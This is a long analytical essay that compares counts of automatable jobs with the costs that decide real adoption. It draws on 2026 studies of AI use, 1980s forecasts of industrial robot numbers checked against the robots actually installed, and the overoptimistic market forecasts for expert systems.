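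Better models produce fewer drafts that need redoing, and employers may stop checking everything once failures become rare. For now they have reason to check. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research group tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but few tests come closer to an ordinary employer's decision.

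The damage from a missed mistake varies far more than the rate of mistakes. Suppose a system handles 10,000 documents a year and one in 200 contains an error that nobody catches. If the documents are product descriptions and each error costs $40 to fix, the yearly cost is $2,000. If they are contracts and each error costs $10,000, the yearly cost is $500,000. An exposure score would be the same in both cases.

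Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to include this cost in a score for 923 occupations. They broke the occupations down into 2,087 activities and had four language models rate each one for how well AI could do it and how bad a failure would be. An activity whose failure could injure or kill someone scored zero, however well AI could do it. One that carried a severe risk of a lawsuit could score at most 0.3 out of 1. Following the O-ring models, the lowest-scoring activity set the score for the whole task. Of the 923 occupations, 41 (4.4 per cent) scored 0.6 or higher, and data scientists scored highest at 0.71.

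The 4.4 per cent figure depends on caps that Gao and Huang chose themselves, so it does not estimate the profitable share. They describe the caps as rules of thumb that still need checking against insurance and settlement data. Loosening or tightening the caps barely changed the ranking of occupations, but it did change their scores. A cap is also a crude way to represent liability. Unless the law requires a human decision, a firm can insure against lawsuits, and the premium would be worth paying if the error rate were low enough.

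The researchers asked 31 experts to rate a sample of 100 activities and compared their ratings with those of language models. On the activities where the models disagreed most with each other, the models' average risk rating was 2.51 out of 5, while experts in law, ethics and management gave an average of 2.86. Managers who would have to answer for a failure may therefore keep a person on work that a calculation based on the models' ratings would assign to a machine.

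### Does cost explain who uses AI?

If costs matter this much, they should help predict which workers use AI. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Exposure*, using a representative survey of German employees linked to data on the workers and their workplaces. They found only a weak relationship between the leading exposure scores and workers' reported AI use.

Their alternative is based on comparative advantage, meaning how the machine's output per dollar compares with a particular worker's. Suppose AI can process an insurance claim for 50 cents, including all the costs of using it. One clerk earns $30 an hour and handles 50 claims an hour, at 60 cents each. Another handles the same number for $20 an hour, at 40 cents each. The clerks do the same task and have the same exposure score, but AI is cheaper than the first clerk and more expensive than the second.

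Applying this to real workers takes three estimates for each task. Lindenlaub and colleagues estimated how productive workers are relative to their pay, since a worker who produces a lot for the wage is hard to undercut. They converted existing exposure scores into a measure of how productive AI would be. Nobody records the full cost of using AI in a particular task, so they inferred it from how often workers use AI, a method economists call revealed preference. The less workers use AI for a task it does well, the higher the estimated cost of using it there.

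The resulting index accounts for almost 60 per cent of the variation in AI use across occupations, compared with 14 per cent for a model based on exposure alone. The two differ substantially for about 30 per cent of workers.

The inferred costs help explain the gap between these figures. The researchers derived them from adoption and then used them to explain adoption, so an index that includes them should fit better than one that doesn't, even if comparative advantage mattered little. A stronger test would use the costs estimated from one group of workers to predict the choices of another group, or of the same workers a few years later.

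The inferred costs also include anything else that keeps people from using AI. If a bank bans chatbots, or its staff have never tried one, the model records a high cost even though the software's price is the same as anywhere else. The index therefore can't separate work that is unprofitable to automate from profitable work that firms haven't yet automated, a distinction forecasters need. Using AI is also a looser test than automation, since a clerk who asks a chatbot to check a letter counts as a user.

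The 14 per cent is low compared with results from other data. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examines the set-up files that people write for AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A measure of which tasks current AI tools can handle accounts for 44 per cent of the variation across occupations in the paper's index of agent use. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.7 between one exposure score and workers' reported use of generative AI, so the score accounts for about half of the variation. Exposure seems to predict use fairly well in some settings and poorly in others.

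Even a perfectly accurate score for each occupation would miss the differences between people in the same job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in most of the occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it. Differences like the one between the two insurance clerks may be part of the reason, as may differences in training, habit and employers' rules.

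### What falling prices change

Defenders of job counts can reply that all these costs are temporary. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, which is faster than the price of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. If the machine's cost is heading towards zero, they can argue, the share of automatable work that is profitable to automate must be heading towards 100 per cent.

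Svanberg and colleagues simulated much slower falls in cost. If the cost of a whole vision system fell by 50 per cent a year, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026, but at 10 per cent a year the share would still be below half in 2042. They also expected progress in general-purpose models to slow. A 13-fold fall is more than 92 per cent a year, much faster than their fastest case.

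But Epoch's figure measures only the price of the model's output, and for many tasks that was never the main expense. Svanberg and colleagues charged 34 cents an hour for a graphics processor, or about $800 a year for one running a full-time worker's hours. On that basis the bakery's computing bill for checking ingredients would be about $240 a year, against a possible saving of $14,000. Even if computing were free, the bakery would still have to pay the engineers, and their pay made the camera too expensive. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the same team argue that if data and staff get cheaper more slowly than computing, they become the bottleneck.

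For the two invented firms, a 13-fold fall in the price of the model cuts the running cost from $2,000 to about $150 per worker. The firm with five workers still loses about $71,000 a year, because set-up, checking and errors cost as much as before.

The small firm gains far more from a ready-made service. If a vendor has already built the system and the firm pays only $50,000 for set-up, or $10,000 a year, the machine costs $70,000 a year and saves $180,000. This is the best argument for a high profitable share, because general-purpose language models already reach customers this way. A five-person firm can subscribe to the same model as a bank, so for tasks that need little customisation, the 88 per cent that Svanberg and colleagues found for shared systems is probably a better guide than the 23 per cent for systems each firm builds for itself.

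Better models reduce some of the other costs more than others. Set-up should get cheaper as models write more of the software that connects them to a firm's records, though people must still clean up those records and decide who may see them. Checking costs fall when models make fewer mistakes, but the reviewer's wage doesn't fall with the price of the model. The damage done by a wrong contract or a missed tumour depends on the customer or patient, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce it.

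Better models also increase the amount of work compatible with machines, and f is the fraction of that work worth automating. Suppose that in the invented occupation, f rises from 0.75 to 0.9 for the tasks machines could already do, while the compatible share grows from 60 to 80 per cent of hours. The newly compatible tasks are harder to check, and only 30 per cent of them are worth automating. The overall value of f is then (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ÷ 0.8, which is still 0.75, although the pay for work worth automating has risen from $27 billion to $36 billion.

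## Industrial robots: the forecasts for 1990 and what was installed

In the early 1980s, two teams of American researchers used different methods to estimate how many U.S. factory jobs robots would take over. One team counted the jobs that robots could do, without considering wages. The other forecast how many robots factories would buy and used that to estimate the number of jobs. By 1991, both estimates could be compared with the number of robots in American factories.

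Industrial robots of that period were programmable arms that moved a tool or part through a fixed sequence of motions. Most welded, sprayed paint, or loaded and unloaded other machines. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, put the US total at 200 in 1970 and nearly 5,500 by the end of 1981. Six firms, three of them in the car industry, owned almost 30 per cent of the robots.

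### Counting the jobs a robot could do

Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie-Mellon University surveyed member firms of the Robot Institute of America, the industry's trade association. They asked what percentage of the jobs in each listed factory occupation robots could do. The sixteen firms that responded gave separate estimates for robots already on sale (Level I) and future robots with a crude sense of sight or touch (Level II).

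The firms' estimates of the share of jobs that robots already on sale could do ranged from 30 to 100 per cent for painters and from 10 to 60 per cent for welders. Ayres and Miller attributed these ranges to differences in what the firms made, how long their production runs were and how much experience they had with robots. They averaged the answers, giving larger firms more weight.

They then multiplied the averages by employment. The metalworking industries had nearly three million workers in the nine occupations that looked easiest to automate. Level I robots could replace nearly half a million of them, and Level II robots about a million. They applied the same percentages to similar tasks in the rest of manufacturing. This gave one million jobs for Level I robots and three million for Level II, out of eight million operatives, the semi-skilled workers who run machines and assemble products.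 In the job-count arithmetic, N is eight million and the compatible share is 12.5 per cent for Level I and 37.5 per cent for Level II.

About two million of the three million jobs come from that last step, although 90 per cent of the firms then using robots were in metalworking. The estimate for other industries therefore assumes that robots could do as much of the work in a food or textile plant as in a car plant. Hunt and Hunt doubted this in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983). They also suspected that weighting by firm size had skewed the averages towards car makers, which were large and the biggest users of robots.

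Ayres and Miller qualified their figures. They thought the displacement would take "at least twenty years". In a later magazine article, which Hunt and Hunt quote, they wrote that robots could "theoretically" replace these workers. They expected the change to be manageable for the country as a whole, and probably less dramatic than the effect of office automation. They also thought it "conceivable" that more sophisticated robots would replace almost all operatives by 2025, when most of the 1981 operatives would have retired or moved on.

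They were less careful about robots in the home. They wrote that there were at least ten uses for a household robot for every use of an industrial one, and they found it impossible to believe that companies would not exploit such a vast market as early as they could. They inferred how soon the market would develop from how large it could be, which is the same step as treating the number of jobs that could be automated as a forecast of how many will be.

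### Losing the caveats

Writers who passed on the Carnegie-Mellon figures tended to raise the number of jobs and bring the date forward. In *When the Robots Punch In* (August 1983), the freelance writer Steve Turner cited a study at the university as finding that robots could already do as many as seven million factory jobs. He added that within a decade they could replace almost all manufacturing workers in the major heavy industries. Ayres and Miller had estimated one million jobs for existing robots and had given 2025 as the date for replacing almost all operatives. *Industrial Robots*, a magazine article from the same period, cites researchers at the university as estimating that only a few million of 24 million industrial jobs would remain by 2010. Both writers may have drawn on other statements by people at Carnegie-Mellon, but neither set of figures matches the 1981 estimates.

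Even Hunt and Hunt, who were hostile to exaggeration, appear to have misread the study. They wrote that it put four million jobs at risk, which is the sum of its one million and three million figures. The larger figure almost certainly includes the smaller one, since a better robot can do any job a simple robot can. The survey averages for painters were 44 per cent for Level I and 66 per cent for Level II, which would add up to 110 per cent of all painters.

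Other public claims had no visible basis in a count of jobs or of robots. Hunt and Hunt collected several:

- Pat Choate, the author of a study of American industry, expected robots and foreign production to displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and a similar number of service workers, many of them in the mid- to late 1980s.
- Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole, who wrote about the jobs of the future, predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians in the United States by 1990.
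- *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be building industrial robots by 1990.

Hunt and Hunt compared these claims with forecasts of robot sales. Even the most optimistic industry forecasts put no more than 150,000 robots in American factories by 1990. At that number, Cetron and O'Toole's claim would mean ten technicians for every robot.

### Forecasting the robots first

Allan and Timothy Hunt were economists at the W. E. Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation in Michigan. They wanted a forecast for a specific date because Michigan officials had asked for help planning worker training, and the officials could not use a total for an indefinite future to decide how many welders to train.

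They began by forecasting how many robots factories would have in 1990, by industry and type of work. For car makers, they relied heavily on the companies' own plans. General Motors, for example, had 302 robots in 1980 and intended to have 14,000 by 1990. For other industries, they used interviews with robot makers and users, along with other people's forecasts. Their forecast was 50,000 to 100,000 robots, up from about 7,000 at the end of 1982.

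The people the Hunts interviewed agreed that a robot worked no faster than a person and replaced one worker per shift. Assuming two shifts a day, the Hunts counted two jobs for every robot and estimated that robots would take over 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990. They expected normal staff turnover to absorb most of the reduction.

The last step was to compare these jobs with employment in each occupation. The table shows their results beside the averages from the Carnegie-Mellon survey.

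| Occupation | Jobs that robots on sale in 1981 could do (Ayres and Miller) | Jobs that robots with simple senses could do (Ayres and Miller) | Jobs that robots would displace by 1990 (Hunt and Hunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 44% | 66% | 9–15% |
| Welders | 27% | 49% | 4–7% |
| Machine operators | 20% | 50% | 4–8% |
| Assemblers | 10% | 30% | 1–3% |

Both studies rank painters first and assemblers last, so the count was a reasonable guide to which workers robots would affect most. But the Hunts expected robots to take over only a fifth to a third of the painting jobs that existing machines could do, and a still smaller proportion of the welding jobs. They expected heavy effects in a few places, including 27 to 37 per cent of painters in the car industry, but put the effect on all US employment at less than 1 per cent.

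### What factories had installed by 1991

In September 1991, the Associated Press's *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* put the number of industrial robots in the United States at 37,000. Every forecast the Hunts had gathered turned out too high, as did both ends of the Hunts' own range. The forecasters included the trade association, Paul Aron of Daiwa Securities, the investment analyst Laura Conigliaro, and Joseph Engelberger, president of the leading robot maker, Unimation. The University of Michigan and a society of manufacturing engineers had also polled a panel of experts, most of whom worked for companies that used robots.

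| Forecaster | Robots in the US in 1990 | Multiple of the 37,000 in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, low growth | 50,000 | 1.4 |
| Trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Aron | 94,000–95,000 | 2.5–2.6 |
| Hunt and Hunt, high growth | 100,000 | 2.7 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| Expert panel | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 4.1 |

If each robot took over two jobs, as the Hunts assumed, 37,000 robots had taken over about 74,000 jobs. That is about three-quarters of the Hunts' lower figure, 7 per cent of the million jobs that Ayres and Miller thought existing robots could do, and 2.5 per cent of their three million. Ayres and Miller gave no figure for 1990, and their twenty years had another decade to run, so the shortfall shows only that their total would have been a poor forecast for the 1980s. The Hunts' two jobs per robot was not a count of what happened, but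 even at four the total would be below 150,000.

In the job-count arithmetic, the 7 per cent is the profitable share multiplied by the diffusion share. We can't tell from the number of robots in use how much of the shortfall came from robots that would have lost money and how much from profitable robots that firms had not yet bought.

The Hunts overestimated how fast the number of robots would grow. Their range implied growth of 30 to 40 per cent a year, and the actual rate was about 21 per cent. Their own book contained the material for a better forecast. It showed that the number of digital computers in the United States had grown by about 25 per cent a year from 1961 to 1979, and the number of numerically controlled machine tools, the technology most similar to robots, by about 15 per cent. The Hunts used these two histories to argue against wilder forecasts, but then chose a rate higher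 than either. Applied to the robots of 1982, the two historical rates give about 41,000 and 21,000 robots by the end of 1990, the first slightly above the actual number and the second well below it.

Slow economic growth does not explain the shortfall. The lower forecast assumed growth of about 2 per cent a year, and the US economy grew faster than that for most of the decade.

The forecasts of sales missed by a wider margin than the forecasts of robots in use. Conigliaro expected Americans to spend over $2 billion on robots in 1990, and Aron expected about $1.9 billion. According to the Associated Press, manufacturers ordered $517 million worth of robots from US companies that year, a record. The 800,000 robot builders predicted in *Newsweek* were also far too many. The Commerce Department's 1991 *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* reports that the surviving American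 robot companies employed 1,345 people in 1989.

Market forecasts were also hard to check because analysts defined the market differently. *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, a 1984 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that analysts expected sales of all programmable factory equipment to rise from under $5 billion to between $20 billion and $30 billion by 1990. But the consulting firm Arthur D. Little put the 1982 market at over $24 billion, because it included computing technology and equipment for moving materials. Robots made up $0.26 billion of that, or about 1 per cent.

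### Why American factories bought so few

Turner's article makes buying a robot look like an easy decision. A robot costs about $50,000, and eight years of maintenance, spare parts and electricity bring the total to $75,000. Two workers, one on each shift, would cost at least $250,000 over the same period.

A robot's price was less than half the cost of putting it to work. Hunt and Hunt reproduce an engineering consultant's breakdown of a typical installation in which a single robot loads a machine. The robot cost $55,000 and the installation $125,000. The rest covered system design, conveyors, controls, safety rails, training and the production lost during start-up. In a welding system with 12 robots, the robots accounted for a third of the $2.5 million cost.

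The full cost matters because, according to the Michigan panel, user industries required a robot to pay for itself within two to three years. On Turner's figures, a robot that replaces two workers saves about $28,000 a year after running costs. It would pay for itself in under two years if the full cost were $50,000, but would take more than four if it were $125,000. A firm applying the industry rule would reject the robot at the higher cost, even though it would save a net total of about $100,000 over its eight years.

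A robot in a single-shift factory would save only one worker's pay, so it would take nine or ten years to pay for itself, longer than its rated life. According to Turner's article, about 85 per cent of American manufacturing was in single-shift factories. A count of compatible jobs includes those in single-shift factories, but robots would not break even in most of these factories.

The Commerce Department attributes the slow American uptake partly to the supply and cost of labour. Companies in Japan, Sweden and West Germany developed early robots because they could not find enough workers, whereas American manufacturers had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than the machines. Many American factories also had older equipment that was hard to connect to a robot.

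The department also blames a historical union bias against automation, but that explanation is harder to believe. By Ayres and Miller's figures, unions represented 86 per cent of operatives in the motor vehicle industry in 1980, compared with 35 per cent of all manufacturing workers. Yet car makers bought more robots than anyone else. A spokesman for the United Auto Workers told the Associated Press that the union's own tradespeople often installed the machines.

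American robot makers also made mistakes. According to the Commerce Department, their early machines were often too complicated, and buyers expected unrealistically large gains in productivity. One large company that had moved from using robots to making them stayed with hydraulic machines after the market had turned decisively to electric ones. These mistakes better explain why imports supplied at least 63 per cent of the American market by 1989 than why the market was small, because a factory that replaced an American robot with a Japanese one still added to the 37,000.

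Dependence on car makers reduced the total number of robots installed. The joint venture between General Motors and the Japanese company Fanuc, which had become the largest seller of robots in the United States, lost $90 million of orders in the 1980s from car makers who cited slow sales and a shortage of cash. Its sales fell to $103 million in 1987 and took until 1990 to reach a record $223 million. The Hunts had based their forecast for the car industry largely on the companies' stated buying plans, which the companies could cancel.

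They had also named many of the other obstacles in advance: the large investment, short payback periods, the reluctance of small firms and the shortage of engineers. One company told them that it had advertised for an engineer with experience of robots and only one application showed any. They still overestimated the number of robots, but because they started with purchases, they had to consider who would buy a robot and when. Ayres and Miller asked firms what a robot could do, and these obstacles don't affect the answer.

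### Five times as many robots in Japan

According to Associated Press figures, Japan had 176,000 industrial robots in 1991, nearly five times as many as the United States. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because the Japanese used the word "robot" for some machines that Americans did not. Ayres and Miller compared only machines that met the American definition, and by their count Japan had just over 11,000 at the start of 1981, nearly three times the American total. Even if a third of Japan's 1991 robots fell outside the American definition, Japan would still have had more than three times as many as the United States.

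American figures had problems too. The trade association adopted its own definition of a robot only in 1979. The definition excluded simple mechanical devices for transferring parts, so analysts had to revise their earlier totals downwards. For the end of 1981, Ayres and Miller put the total at nearly 5,500 robots, and the association put it at 4,700. Differences of this size don't change the comparison between Japan and the United States, or the conclusion that the forecasts for 1990 were too high.

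Japanese and American factories could buy the same machines. Americans had invented the industrial robot, and by 1991 the joint venture between General Motors and Fanuc was importing most of its robots from Japan. A survey of firms in both countries about what robots could do would probably have found similar answers for similar jobs. The countries' different mixes of industries would have changed the totals somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a fivefold difference in the number of robots. The United States also had fewer robots per production worker than Japan, Sweden, Germany and Italy.

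The difference was mainly in what a robot was worth to the buyer. Patrick McGibbon, a robot analyst at the Commerce Department, told the Associated Press that labour in Japan and Germany was harder to find and more expensive. Where welders are expensive, a factory compares the robot's price with their wages. Where it can't hire a welder, it compares the price with the profit on the orders it would otherwise refuse, which may be much larger. A count of existing jobs misses this second kind of demand because it leaves out unfilled jobs.

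Government support also mattered. The Commerce Department says that Japanese and Western European robot makers received substantial public aid, while most American support for robot research went to space and military projects with few commercial uses.

Japan's experience also partly supports the count. American factories could evidently have used many more robots than they did, so the jobs that Ayres and Miller listed were real candidates for automation. But even in Japan, 176,000 robots at two jobs each amount to 352,000 jobs, about a third of the million that the robots available a decade earlier could supposedly have taken over in the United States.

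### Almost all operatives by 2025

Ayres and Miller's remark about 2025 can now be checked. American factories would have needed four million robots to take over eight million jobs, if each robot did two of them. The whole world had five million robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

American factories installed 38,400 robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). People in the industry told the Hunts that a robot would last 10 to 15 years. If American factories had bought 38,400 a year for 15 years and every robot were still running, they would have 576,000. At two jobs each, those robots would do the work of about 1.15 million operatives, or 14 per cent of the eight million. At three jobs each, which is possible where a robot runs around the clock, they would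 do the work of 1.7 million, or about 22 per cent. On the first calculation, it has taken robots more than 44 years to displace about as many American jobs as Ayres and Miller thought the machines of 1981 could do.

No country has come close to replacing almost all its operatives with robots. South Korea, which has the most robots for the size of its workforce, has 1,220 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to Computer & Automation's *International Federation of Robotics*. Germany has 449, and the United States ranks eighth. If each robot does two jobs, South Korea's robots do the work of 2,440 people for every 10,000 employed, or about a fifth of the manufacturing jobs there would be without them. By comparison, operatives made up about two-fifths of American manufacturing employment when Ayres and Miller were writing.

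American factory employment fell from 20.5 million in 1978 to fewer than 13 million now. The drop is nearly as large as the eight million operatives of 1981, but it does not show that the remark came true, because robots can account for only a small part of it. Factories also bought many other machines, reorganised their work and lost business to imports. Hunt and Hunt calculated that if output per worker kept rising by 2.1 per cent a year and total output stayed the same, American manufacturing would lose 4.6 million jobs by 1990, at least 23 times as many as they expected robots to displace.

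Sartor and colleagues, whose index of robot exposure is the present-day equivalent of the 1981 survey, give a reason to expect faster adoption this time. Deployment and integration are still bigger barriers than the price of the hardware, as they were when the robot was $55,000 of a $125,000 installation, and firms also need skilled people to program and maintain the machines. A robot that can learn a new task without an engineer could cut all three costs. That would make robots profitable in many of the small factories and single-shift plants that could not justify one in the 1980s.

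## Expert systems: the 1980s market forecasts and what followed

While factories were buying robots for manual work, other buyers were trying expert systems, programs meant to do some of the work of doctors, engineers and loan officers. Expert systems are a closer precedent for today's AI than robots are, because they automated judgement instead of movement. In 1985 a market research firm forecast that American sales of AI software, most of it for expert systems, would reach almost $900 million a year by 1990. Actual sales were probably less than half of that, and most of the leading companies lost money.

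### Rules taken from specialists

An expert system contained rules in the form "if these facts hold, then draw this conclusion", and a general program, the inference engine, that applied them to each case. Researchers at Stanford University built one of the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, describes one of MYCIN's rules: if a patient has meningitis that may be bacterial, the stained culture shows no organisms, and the patient has serious burns, then the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* may be one of the causes. The system's recommendations were about as accurate as a physician's.

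To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, worked out the rules the specialist seemed to follow, and wrote them as code. Since the rules were separate from the inference engine, the same engine could work on another subject once somebody had written new rules for it. Software companies sold the engine alone as a "shell", and customers wrote the rules themselves.

Expert systems were appealing because specialists are scarce and a set of rules is easy to copy. A bank could put its best loan officer's judgement in every branch and keep it after the officer retired. Some of these systems succeeded. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to work out which parts each customer's machine needed. American Express used an expert system to help decide whether to approve card purchases, and Phillips reports that the productivity savings alone earned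 the company a return of 45 to 67 per cent a year.

### Forecasts built from vendors' expectations

INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), a report by a Californian market research firm, put sales of AI applications at $65 million in 1984 and expected them to grow by 50 per cent a year from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990. It forecast that expert-system applications would grow from $55 million to $455 million over those five years, and shells and AI programming languages from $20 million to $230 million. The rest was natural-language software, which turned typed English questions into database commands. INPUT told readers to assume a margin of error of 10 per cent.

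A second report, INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence* (1986), covered France, Italy, the United Kingdom and West Germany. It was as optimistic as the American forecast, predicting that sales would rise from $80 million in 1986 to about $750 million in 1991. Phillips found much higher forecasts from 1986, which put the 1990 AI market at $2 billion (the magazine *Financial World*) and $12 billion (the consulting firm Arthur D. Little).

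None of INPUT's figures came from a count of jobs. For the American forecast, its researchers interviewed companies that sold AI and read trade periodicals and government reports. They used a questionnaire to ask each vendor how many organisations had bought its products, how many people it employed on AI, and what revenue growth it expected that year. For the European forecast, they contacted 52 vendors and interviewed 127 computer users.

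These forecasts contained no N, w or s, so their failure can't show that job counts are wrong. It does show how far a forecast can miss when it allows too little for what customers must spend after they buy the software, and job-count arithmetic leaves out those costs altogether. INPUT described its European figures as a realistic assessment, not an upper bound, so the forecasts can't be defended as ceilings.

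The buyers were not mainly trying to cut payrolls either. When INPUT asked the European vendors which customer need mattered most, 30 per cent chose improving the customer's own computing department, while only 5 per cent chose cost reduction and another 5 per cent employee productivity.

Vendors were also a poor source for long-range forecasts. Many were start-ups growing from almost nothing, and INPUT noted that some had doubled their sales and marketing staff. The US Defense Department paid for much of the early work, and Phillips reports that a founder of Inference, one of the four leading American expert-system companies, thought government sponsorship had created an artificial market for the tools. Growth in government-funded sales was weak evidence of demand from insurers and manufacturers, who would have to spend their own money.

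### How much companies sold

Phillips compares the forecasts for 1990 with actual AI revenues of around $400 million. INPUT's forecast was about twice that figure, *Financial World*'s five times and Arthur D. Little's thirty times. But she warns that accurate numbers are "extremely difficult to come by" and that reputable magazines printed very different totals for the same year.

The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) gives a more detailed estimate for North America in 1993, which includes systems that companies built for themselves.

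| Kind of software | INPUT's forecast for 1990 | Commerce Department's estimate for 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems and the tools to build them | $685 million | $350 million |
| Natural-language systems | $200 million | $64 million |
| Total | $885 million | $414 million |

This comparison understates the forecast's error, because INPUT was predicting what customers would pay vendors, and $171 million of the $350 million was work that companies did in-house. Without that work, expert-system sales were about $180 million, roughly a quarter of what INPUT had forecast for three years earlier. Sales had grown by about 12 per cent a year from INPUT's figure of $75 million for 1985, instead of the 56 per cent it expected. Forecasters of robot sales in the same decade also overestimated growth, though by less.

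The two figures for actual sales don't agree. The Commerce Department reports that vendors' revenue from every kind of AI more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, to slightly over $200 million. Sales in 1990 must therefore have been well below $400 million, unless the larger figure includes items the department left out, such as specialised computers or overseas sales. Either way, the 1985 forecast was at least twice actual sales, and it may have been more than four times as high.

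Evidence on use is patchier. For *Expert systems* (1988), Johnson, Hewett and colleagues at the research firm Ovum contacted 29 banks in the US and Europe known for advanced work in the field. They found working systems in 19, and at least seven of the 12 systems they studied closely had gone into service within the past year. Until mid-1987, they wrote, systems that companies described as operational had often turned out to be trials. Because these banks were leaders, the proportion with working systems was surely lower elsewhere.

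Some of the systems were clearly worth having. Security Pacific, a Californian bank, reported that its fraud detector saved $144,000 in one weekend, and the French Banque Hervet cut the time for a small-business loan decision from ten days to an hour and a half. On this evidence Johnson and colleagues expected a "second wave", with sales growing by more than 30 per cent a year well into the 1990s. If vendors' revenue only a little more than doubled in five years, actual growth was closer to 15 per cent a year. But they were right to expect that expert systems would spread gradually into mainstream computing.

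### The costs after the purchase

INPUT's researchers knew about most of the obstacles. In the 1986 survey they asked vendors and computer users which ones were serious.

| Obstacle | Vendors calling it serious | Users calling it serious |
|---|---|---|
| Too little experience and too few proven techniques | 55% | 30% |
| Shortage of trained knowledge engineers | 45% | 20% |
| Slowness of getting knowledge out of specialists | 40% | 10% |
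| Difficulty of programming and maintaining systems | 35% | 25% |
| Lack of development funds | 30% | 10% |

Vendors worried more than users about all of these problems, probably because vendors had built systems and many users had not. INPUT expected better tools and methods to ease the problems, and forecast growth of 56 per cent a year.

The purchase price was the most visible cost. In 1985 shells cost up to $80,000, only a few people in a company would use the software, and each of them needed a $30,000 workstation. For one user, a shell at that price and a workstation came to $22,000 a year over five years, not including the work of writing the rules.

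Prices then fell quickly. By 1987, according to Johnson and colleagues, tools that cost $3,000 to $10,000 were bringing in more revenue than those that cost $30,000 to $100,000, and by 1988 Paperback Software was selling a shell for $99. Johnson and colleagues concluded from the sales of tools at around $100 that expert systems were not a mass market, which suggests that the price of the software had not been the main barrier. The cheap shells did less than the expensive ones, but both came without the knowledge an expert system needs, and adding that knowledge cost more than the software.

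A manager at the British software firm Systems Designers told INPUT that programming was at most 25 per cent of the problem, and that the rest was specification, documentation, management and testing. On a $400,000 project with $100,000 of programming, a shell that halved the programming cost would save the customer $50,000, an eighth of the total. The first prototype at American Express had 520 rules and took six months to build.

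Few people could do this work. An executive of the Carnegie Group, another of the four leading companies, estimated in about 1984 that the United States had fewer than a thousand knowledge engineers. Suppose there were exactly a thousand, that each system took four of them a year to build, and that one of the four then had to stay to maintain it. In the first year they could build 250 systems. In the second year 250 engineers would be maintaining those systems, and the other 750 could build only about 187 more. Without more engineers, the total could never pass 1,000 systems, however many jobs suited the technology.

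The shortage pushed the vendors from software towards services. They had expected to sell software, which costs almost nothing to copy, but customers couldn't fill the shells without help. In the last six months of 1985, Teknowledge, also one of the four, made half its sales from services and a quarter from software. In 1986 the Carnegie Group got 90 per cent of its revenue from custom work. A consulting business can grow only as fast as it hires, so the vendors couldn't grow as fast as a software company.

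Expert systems needed maintenance for as long as they were in use. Someone had to update the rules when products, prices and regulations changed, and the systems gave unreliable answers in cases the rules didn't cover. DEC ran a formal training programme for knowledge engineers and had a skilled in-house group to maintain XCON and a companion system. INPUT warned in 1985 that maintenance could make some applications uneconomic. In the break-even condition for automating a task, maintenance adds a specialist's salary to the annual running cost. A company the size of DEC could spread that salary over thousands of orders, but a small firm could not.

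Special hardware made things worse for a time. AI researchers mostly programmed in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers, so several companies sold machines designed for it. Symbolics, the largest, had more than half of a $200 million market in 1986. Ordinary workstations improved faster and sold in far greater numbers, and the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 in 1981 to $40,000 in 1987. Its rival Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in 1987, and Symbolics did so in 1993.

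The collapse ruined the manufacturers but helped users, who could now run expert systems on computers they already owned. The collapse can't directly explain why INPUT's forecast was too high, because the forecast excluded special hardware sold without software. Lisp itself did more lasting damage. Customers kept their data in systems written in other languages, and few of their programmers knew Lisp, so somebody had to write a connection to every database the expert system needed. In INPUT's 1986 survey, 75 per cent of users called linking AI to databases an important development, a higher share than for any other development.

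All four leading American companies lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988. The Commerce Department found that four publicly owned AI vendors had combined losses of $106 million on revenue of $473 million from 1988 to 1993. Palladian, which sold a financial adviser for $95,000 a copy, raised more than $20 million, never sold much more than $3 million a year, and closed in 1989.

Phillips blames management for much of this. The founders were often academics who talked about reasoning techniques to customers who wanted a problem solved. Bad management explains the failure of a company better than it explains a small market, since better-run competitors would have taken the sales. Neuron Data, which avoided Lisp and sold to owners of ordinary computers, reached more than 10,000 licensees, but found that customers built impressive programs and seldom put them into use.

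### Rules inside ordinary software

Sales of expert systems understate how much companies used the technique. INPUT itself predicted in 1986 that the separate market for AI would break up within five years as its products merged with other software. Sales of merged products fall outside the category a forecaster is tracking. For example, if a database company adds a rule-processing feature at no extra charge, use of the technique rises without adding to recorded sales of expert systems.

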